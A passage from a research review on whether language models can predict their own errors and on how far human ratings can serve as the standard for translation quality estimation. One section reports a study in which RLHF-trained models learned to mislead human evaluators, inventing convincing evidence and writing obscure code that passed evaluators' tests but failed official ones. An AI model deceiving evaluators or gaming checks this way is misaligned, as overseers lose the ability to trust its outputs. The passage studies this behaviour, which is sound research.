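With the answer shown, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes much better than Llama did. The paper attributes this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, since a judge who knows the answer can recognise a wrong one. Qwen gets 83.5% of the exam questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama. On AUROC, $\Delta$ was −0.02 with the answer shown and 0.01 without it, so self-prediction had no real advantage.

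The question-only accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because a baseline that always predicted "right" would score roughly 78% on Llama and 83% on Qwen, about what the trained models achieved. The similarity between the accuracies therefore shows little, and the argument depends on the AUROC figures.

Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so the team also ran a larger comparison in which five smaller models judged their own and one another's answers without additional training. The models again showed no advantage in judging their own answers, with an average AUROC of 0.685 on their own and 0.694 on another model's. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models, and it judged its own answers least well.

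If self-knowledge doesn't help, one predictor can learn from many models' mistakes. The team trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. Its average AUROC on the exam questions was 0.866, against 0.825 for predictors each trained on a single model's record. It also beat a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record, by 0.867 to 0.835. The team then used it to select which of Llama3-70B's answers to keep, allowing at most 5% of the kept answers to be wrong. This kept 30 percentage points more of the answers than selecting by Llama3-70B's own confidence.

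This second result isn't a clean test of privileged access, because the general predictor was trained on eight times as many answers as each of the predictors it was compared with. It does show that data about other models' mistakes can make up for whatever extra information a model has about its own. The general predictor transferred well to Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, but less well to a new set of trivia questions. It still ranked those answers well, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average until the team corrected them with a small sample of marked answers.

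### What agreement between models can hide

Models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes privileged information hard to detect. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of 100 questions. A score that perfectly tracked B's success would be right about A 80 times out of 100, without using any information about A. Any privileged information A has would have to be detected against that baseline.

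In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a test to address this problem. They recorded each model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer, at the end of the question and before any answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the target model would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's own hidden states, and an external probe used another model's. They trained both probes on all kinds of questions, but the crucial comparison used only test questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly, about a fifth of the total.

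The table gives the AUROC of the self-probe minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
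| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On all questions together, only Gemma's self-probe had an advantage. On the disagreements, every self-probe had a small but statistically significant advantage on factual questions, and none had one on mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from retrieving memories, which differ from model to model, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem can be seen from the problem itself.

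The poet's birth year probably leaves a faint trace. The paper also reports each gap as a share of the distance from the external probe's score to a perfect score, so the scores can be calculated. On the TriviaQA disagreements, Gemma's self-probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 and the external probe about 0.50. For Llama, the figures were about 0.50 and 0.49, so the self-probe did no better than chance despite its significant advantage.

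The comparison also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. In the example with 100 questions, a score that tracks B's success is wrong about A on all 20 disagreements. Some of the gap may therefore come from B's private signal misleading the external probe, rather than from A's signal helping the self-probe. That would still be evidence that models have private signals, but the gap would be a poor measure of how useful they are. A service receives all the questions, including the four fifths on which the models agree, and there the external probe did about as well as the self-probe.

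None of this work involved translation, which seems to mix the two kinds of difficulty. Whether a system has learned that *Masche* can mean a stitch is a matter of memory, like the poet's birth year. But anyone who reads a long sentence full of nested clauses can see that it is hard to translate. If the pattern carries over, a translation system's private information would mostly concern words and names.

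### Asking a model to check its answer

A user who can't inspect a model's hidden states can still ask it whether its answer is right. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested when asking works better than using the model's likelihood score. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions, and each model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then asked the same model whether that answer was true or false, and measured its confidence as the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False".

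Phalod compared this self-check with two likelihood scores, one based on the average log-probability per token and the other on the total for the whole option. Both scores are available once the model has answered, while the self-check needs another run. The table shows AUROC on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard reasoning questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

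| Model | ARC: average | ARC: self-check | ARC: total | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
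| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On ARC, the self-check was clearly useful for three of the models. The other two answered only about 28% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, and a model that can't answer a question has little basis for checking the answer. On TruthfulQA, the total beat the self-check for every model, and TinyLlama's self-check usually gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones. Describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's TruthfulQA score from 0.548 to 0.620.

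The contrast probably arises because a model that rechecks its answer can catch a slip in reasoning but not a misconception it has learned. It will confirm the misconception when asked, just as a system that has learned to translate *eventuell* as "eventually" will approve its own mistranslation. Phalod offers a similar explanation but points out that the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

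Even on ARC, which score works better depends on the cut-off. When Qwen-7B kept half of its answers, 12.1% of them were wrong with the self-check and 14.8% with the total. When it kept 80%, 27.1% were wrong with the self-check and 23.5% with the total. The two scores were also applied to slightly different sets of answers, because the total sometimes led to a different option.

A model's success at checking its own answers doesn't show that it knows more about them than an outsider does, because another model might check them better. In the comparison of five untrained judges, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.695 at judging its own exam answers, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.823 on the same answers. A model's scores for its own output may also be too high, as UvA-MT's likelihoods were at WMT25.

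### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The best evidence for privileged access comes from tests in which a model predicts what it will do, rather than whether it is right. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the reply or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Each predictor trained on 30,000 examples and was then tested on new kinds of prompt.

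Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. The average advantage of predicting oneself, $\Delta$, is about 15 points, far larger than any advantage in the tests on errors. More training data didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often than the old (35.4% against 21.7%), although this training included no questions about the model itself.

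The proposed mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model works out its reply internally and then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the advantage was limited to short replies. Models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, for example. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that the models needed special training before they showed much sign of introspection, and that the experiment didn't control for how similar the two models were. A model could predict itself best simply because no other model behaves so much like it.

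Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a smaller advantage without any special training. A model might decide whether a described patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predicted its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

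If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

To test for privileged access, the team replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 points for GPT-5. Part of this may come from the reasoning that most of the models write before answering, which the outside model couldn't read. Gemma 3 writes none, so its 1.7 points are the best evidence of introspection itself. But the outside models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the family. Between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion.

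### Knowing one's behaviour and knowing one's errors

A model that always gives 1871 as the poet's birth year could predict that answer perfectly without being able to tell whether it is true. The answer depends only on the model, but whether it is wrong also depends on the world. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, noting that the model in their tests could compute the property from its own reply, whereas whether a reply is correct depends on facts the model cannot access directly.

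When a service decides whether to reject a translation, an outside estimator can already read it, so the system's ability to predict its own words gives it no advantage. But the translation doesn't show how likely the system was to write something else. Models can learn to predict this too. After training on its own replies, Llama estimated how often it would give each possible answer with an average error of 8.7 points on one task, compared with 21.3 for GPT-4o. Such estimates are useful only to the extent that answers that vary more are also more often wrong. A system that makes the same mistake every time will correctly predict that its answer won't vary.

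Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their own general tendencies. They measured how often 12 models showed certain behaviors under different conditions, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure in each of several exam subjects, and asked the models to predict these rates. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over nine evaluations. It also shows the result for the evaluation closest to testing knowledge of errors, which measures success on exam questions by subject.

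| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Exam success by subject |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. On the exam questions, models mostly struggle with the same subjects, so other models' results were by far the best guide to which subjects a model would find hard, and self-knowledge could add little. But self-prediction did no better on evaluations where the models differed a great deal. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable improvement, though the data couldn't rule out a small one.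 The one clear effect of naming the model in the question was to lower its estimates of its own harmful behaviour by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results don't contradict *Looking Inward*. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can report a property of a single reply because it computes that reply while processing the question. A rate across hundreds of situations isn't computed in any one run, so there is nothing for the network to report. The correctness of a translation is an intermediate case, because it concerns a single output but the network doesn't compute it.

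### Reading the network and asking it

A probe and a self-check can disagree about the same answer. A probe looks for patterns in the model's hidden states, its internal numbers, that accompany mistakes, so the model doesn't have to put anything into words. A self-check is another output, so it can share the answer's misconceptions and change with the wording of the prompt. The small advantage that *Masked by Consensus* found on factual questions came from hidden states, while the tests that asked models about their errors found no advantage.

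Access to internal states doesn't guarantee better predictions, however. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team then gave another model the original conversation and asked it to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Three tools for interpreting hidden states didn't improve its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that caused it, but one tool's output described the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from spotting an error,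 so these results are a reason for caution about using internal states to spot errors, but they don't rule it out.

In their 2020 appendix, Xiao, Gomez and Gal called their problem "introspection", meaning that a system has to decide how confident it is in its output. BLEUVar estimates that confidence by comparing the system's dropout samples. This is closer to reading the network than to asking it, and closer still to the experiments with edited prompts, which also change something and check whether the output changes. Unlike a probe, BLEUVar needs no examples marked right or wrong. Because it doesn't use self-report, the successes and failures of self-report aren't evidence for or against it.

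BLEUVar is private only in that someone has to run the system to compute it. Anyone can then give the resulting number to an outside estimator. A direct test for translation would train one estimator on the source and the output, train another on the same texts plus the system's internal scores, and compare how well they predict human ratings. Specia and colleagues did roughly this in 2009, and the internal features helped only slightly. Repeating the test with a current translation system and model judge would show how much of that small gain remains.

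## Whether human ratings are the right standard

Many experiments treat disagreement between a model's confidence score and human ratings as an error in the score. That is fair only if the raters are right. If one rater gives a translation 90 and another gives it 40, at least one of them has misjudged it, or they want different things from a translation.

### How far raters agree

In the 2020 data from Fomicheva and colleagues, two raters differed by 11 to 14 points on average, but the initial ratings differed by more, because the team replaced outliers. Suppose two raters give a fluent translation 85 and 80, and a third notices that it names the wrong river and gives it 35. The procedure discards the 35 and brings in new raters until one gives a score closer to the other two. This removes careless ratings, but it can also remove the only rating that accounts for a real error. An earlier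 study that the team cites found an average difference of 25 points.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any score can correlate with their ratings. If raters make independent errors, the highest possible correlation with the average of *n* ratings is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation of quality across translations and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of one rater's errors. An average difference of 14 points between two raters implies a $\sigma_E$ of about 12. The Estonian translations varied enormously in quality, with a $\sigma_Q$ of about 36, so with six raters the limit is 0.99. Even if raters differed by 25 points, it would be 0.97. For German, where most translations were good, it is about 0.8. The dropout-averaged likelihood, D-TP, reached only 0.64 for Estonian and 0.26 for German, so random disagreement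 among raters explains little of the shortfall. The calculation can't detect errors that all six raters share.

At WMT25, Lavie and colleagues tested how well the second annotator's scores identified the translations that the first had rated below 10, and how closely the errors marked by the two annotators overlapped. The table gives both results as F1 scores. The score for marked errors compares the annotations character by character, with half credit if both annotators marked a character but disagreed about the error's severity.

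| Translation from English into | Very bad translations | Marked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 86% | 60% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 57% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 38% |
| Estonian | 24% | 33% |
| Russian | 13% | 26% |

Agreement on marked errors was highest in Maasai, at 93%, because annotators often marked the whole text as wrong, and lowest in Japanese and Chinese, at about 12%. Annotators marked errors at nearly the same overall rate in both rounds (33.6% and 32.5%), so a difference in overall strictness probably isn't the main cause of the low overlap. Scoring each translation separately and averaging the results gives higher agreement, such as 64% for Japanese, probably because two annotators who both find nothing wrong then count as agreeing fully.

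Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the low agreement on very bad translations in Estonian and Russian, although rare cases are harder to agree on. The annotators agreed far better in Serbian, where very bad translations were also rare. When few translations are very bad, flagging every translation gives an F1 of about twice their share. The weakest automatic scorer reached an F1 of only 7% in Serbian and 8% in Estonian, so the share can't have been much above 4% in either language.

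The type of mistake is a likelier explanation. Lavie and colleagues note that agreement was high in the languages where some systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script, which any native reader will notice. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether a clumsy Estonian paragraph deserves 8 points or 25, but only a score of 8 would place it among the very bad ones. A confidence score's failure to predict the lowest Russian ratings is therefore weak evidence against the score.

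Averaging over many texts makes ratings more stable, but the results can still be surprising. Professional translators wrote the reference translations at WMT25, yet annotators' scores placed them 9th to 11th of 19 in Russian and 11th to 13th of 19 in Chinese. In Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the professional translation was alone in first place. Lavie and colleagues treat the Russian and Chinese references as poor translations, which may be right, but they infer this from the same ratings.

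### Six editors of the same translations

If raters differ this much, the choice of rater might determine which confidence score looks best. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examined this for 14 signals that might reveal which words of a translation are wrong, using data from 12 translation directions and three translation systems.

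Ten signals came from inside the translation system: the probability of each word, the entropy of the system's choice, the mean and variance of the word's log-probability over 10 dropout runs, three measures of how the prediction forms from layer to layer, two measures of how widely attention spreads, and one measure of how smoothly the layers transform the text. The other four came from two sizes of XCOMET, a trained estimator that marks errors. The team used each size for both yes-or-no labels and graded scores.

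Most of the data had one set of labels, but for some Italian and Dutch translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts, six professional translators each corrected the same text. Any word that an editor changed counted as wrong. The table shows results for the six Italian editors. Average precision is high if a signal ranks the changed words above the others, and random ranking gives a value equal to the share of words changed. The F1 scores use the best cut-off for each editor.

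| Editor | Words changed | Average precision: word probability | Average precision: dropout variance | Average precision: spread of attention | F1: dropout variance | F1: XCOMET-XL labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
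| 5 | 22% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 18% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Dropout variance had the highest average precision of the ten internal signals, or tied for it, for all six Italian editors and all six Dutch ones. This is a better result than it had for whole sentences in 2020. The order of the other signals varied by editor. For example, the spread of attention did as well as dropout variance for editor 3 but no better than chance for editor 4.

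The comparison with XCOMET-XL also depended on the editor. Its labels did better than dropout variance for editors 1, 2 and 4, but worse for editors 5 and 6, who changed the most words. The labels are the same for every editor, whereas a continuous signal such as dropout variance can have a lower cut-off for someone who changes a lot. Part of the apparent difference in accuracy therefore comes from how much each editor tends to change. XCOMET's graded scores, which can also have a cut-off for each editor, did better on average than dropout variance in every dataset where the team tested both.

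Sarti and colleagues found the rankings generally consistent. But with one editor's labels, the confidence intervals of the better signals largely overlapped, so the signal that ranks first in a study with one rater per text may do so by chance.

One Italian sentence shows why editors' labels differ. The English source is a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the system translated the phrase literally as having to make an extra jump. All six editors changed part of the phrase. One used *fanno i salti mortali*, an idiom about somersaults that means going to great lengths. Another wrote that people take an extra step, and a third that they go to a lot of trouble. The third editor also changed "people" to "iPhone users", which marks "people" as an error although it is a correct translation.

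The team then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the number of editors who had changed each word. As they added editors, the signals' correlations with these counts rose, and dropout variance gained more than the other strong signals. The team suggests that a system's uncertainty might help predict disagreement among people. But adding editors also averages out random differences in the labels, which would raise the correlation of any signal that detects errors. A stricter test would check whether dropout variance can distinguish words that about half the editors changed from words that all or none of them changed.

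The source of the labels may matter less to working translators than these comparisons suggest. The Italian and Dutch corrections come from a larger experiment in which some translators saw suspect words highlighted. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) reports only modest differences between highlights made by people and those made by machines. How much the highlights helped depended heavily on the type of text, the language and the editor's speed.

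### What an average leaves out

Suppose a payment app uses the informal *du* to tell German users that a payment has failed. Half of the raters expect *du* from an app and give the message 90. The other half want the formal *Sie* from a company that handles their money, and give it 50. The average is 70, a score that no rater gave. If five of six raters had preferred *Sie*, the average would have been 57, so the rating depends partly on the choice of raters.

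Suppose everyone gives 70 to another translation, which uses *Sie* but has an awkward phrase. A score that perfectly predicted average ratings would be the same for both messages. But if the company expects a complaint from anyone who would rate a message below 60, it should expect complaints from half of the first message's readers and none of the second's. To tell the messages apart, the company needs a score that predicts how ratings are distributed, for example a 50% chance that a reader would give the first message about 90 and a 50% chance of about 50.

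In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) worked out how to test such predictions when people choose among labels. For each pair of sentences they used, 100 people had decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs were borderline cases, on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

Calibration tests usually treat the majority's label as correct. Suppose that for each pair, 60% of people choose the same label, and a model gives that label a probability of exactly 60%. The model then counts as correct every time with a confidence of 60%, so its calibration error is 0.40, even though its confidence equals the share of people who chose the label.

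The usual measure of calibration also gave a poor score to a predictor that used the actual shares of real human votes. Its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model. RoBERTa's error fell to 0.03 after temperature scaling, which adjusts how sharply a model's probabilities favour its top choice.

Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's probabilities $f_c(x)$ and the shares of people $\pi_c(x)$ who chose each label *c*:

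$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|f_c(x) - \pi_c(x)\right|$$

If people split 60/30/10 and the model predicts 90/5/5, the distance is 0.30. On this measure, the perfect predictor scores 0 and RoBERTa averages 0.26. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ordinary calibration error but brought it only slightly closer to people's opinions, with an average distance of 0.22. Matching the amount of disagreement isn't enough either, because a prediction of 10/30/60 has the same entropy as the 60/30/10 votes but gives the most popular label the lowest probability.

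Translation researchers seldom have enough ratings for this kind of test. If 70% of all readers prefer one translation to another, a random sample of six will split evenly almost a fifth of the time. Careless raters also add variation, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that real disagreement is hard to separate from noise.

Models' uncertainty doesn't match people's well unless the models are trained to match it, at least for images. Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, compared six estimates of a network's uncertainty with the disagreement among people who had labelled the same pictures. The best correlations on three collections were 0.24, 0.005 and 0.35. The last two collections had only about four to six labels per picture, so their measures of human disagreement were noisy. But the first had fifty labels per picture,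 so noise isn't the whole explanation for the low correlations.

Training on the proportions of people who chose each label, instead of a single correct label, raised the correlations from 0.22, 0.003 and 0.34 to 0.34, 0.09 and 0.47. For pictures that people labelled correctly and the network got wrong, no method's correlation exceeded 0.10, so the network's uncertainty about those pictures had little to do with people's uncertainty.

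A mismatch between a model's confidence and human ratings isn't always a fault. A model that hasn't learned what a frog looks like should have low confidence about a clear photograph of one, even if fifty raters all agree that it is a frog. Its confidence should match the spread of human judgement only once it has learned what the raters know. Until then, a score used to reject outputs has to reflect both the raters' disagreement and the gaps in what the model has learned.

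### Wrong answers that raters approve

People can also agree on a rating and be wrong. Researchers can often detect such errors in mathematics and programming, because a sum has one correct answer and a program can be run on inputs whose correct outputs are known, but they can't test a translation's tone this way.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's outputs with known answers, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This training rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each choice was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program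 the model wrote, and could run it on their own tests.

The team trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward based on users' general preferences among chatbot replies. For programs, the team rewarded passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
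|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. They were still putting in the effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

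The trained models had become better at passing people's checks. They invented or selected evidence that sounded convincing, and they wrote tangled programs that were hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one case, the later model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the official tests, even though it failed the evaluator's first test.

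Evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with actual correctness (0.49), so high agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. If a confidence score correctly gave low values to 100 wrong programs from the trained model, it would disagree with the evaluators about 48 of them. Adjusting the score to agree with the evaluators would make it worse.

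The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short. Evaluators with a few hours would have caught more errors. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

The experiment also doesn't show that the models' own confidence would have been a better guide. The team tried a classifier that reads a model's hidden states, but it did little better than chance at detecting incorrect programs from the RLHF model, even though a similar classifier had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. A model's confidence score may therefore also be wrong when the raters are.

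### When readers' judgement is part of quality

Most text is written for people, and their judgement is part of what makes it good. If nearly every fluent reader finds a translation stilted, no test could show that it reads naturally. Likewise, a joke that never amuses anyone isn't funny. For properties like these, a confidence score that disagrees with what readers generally think is wrong about quality, even if it accurately reflects the state of the system.

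Philosophers call such properties response-dependent, meaning that whether something has the property depends on how suitable people would respond to it in suitable conditions. An individual response can therefore be mistaken. A joke can be funny even if someone who doesn't speak the language fails to laugh, and a rater in a hurry can overlook a clumsy sentence. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' passage task made mistakes, but the answers they were judged against were themselves the judgements of three to five people who had no time limit.

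Much of translation doesn't depend on readers' responses in this way. If a leaflet turns 5 mg into 50 mg, the dose is wrong even if every rater gives it 95. But readers decide whether the leaflet sounds kind. Similarly, tests can check a program's output, but programmers have to judge whether its code is pleasant to read. A single rating of a translation from 0 to 100 combines accuracy and tone, so a low correlation with confidence doesn't show which of them confidence failed to track. A hospital could check numbers and drug names separately and use ratings for the rest.

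When a confidence score and a rating disagree, a team can ask the raters to look again, with the low-confidence words highlighted and no time limit. If the raters then lower their rating, the score was right by their own standard. But highlights can also lead people to change their minds without good reason. For this reason, Sarti and colleagues analyzed only editors who had not seen highlighted words. The team should therefore also highlight some words at random, and count only the changes beyond those that random highlights produce.
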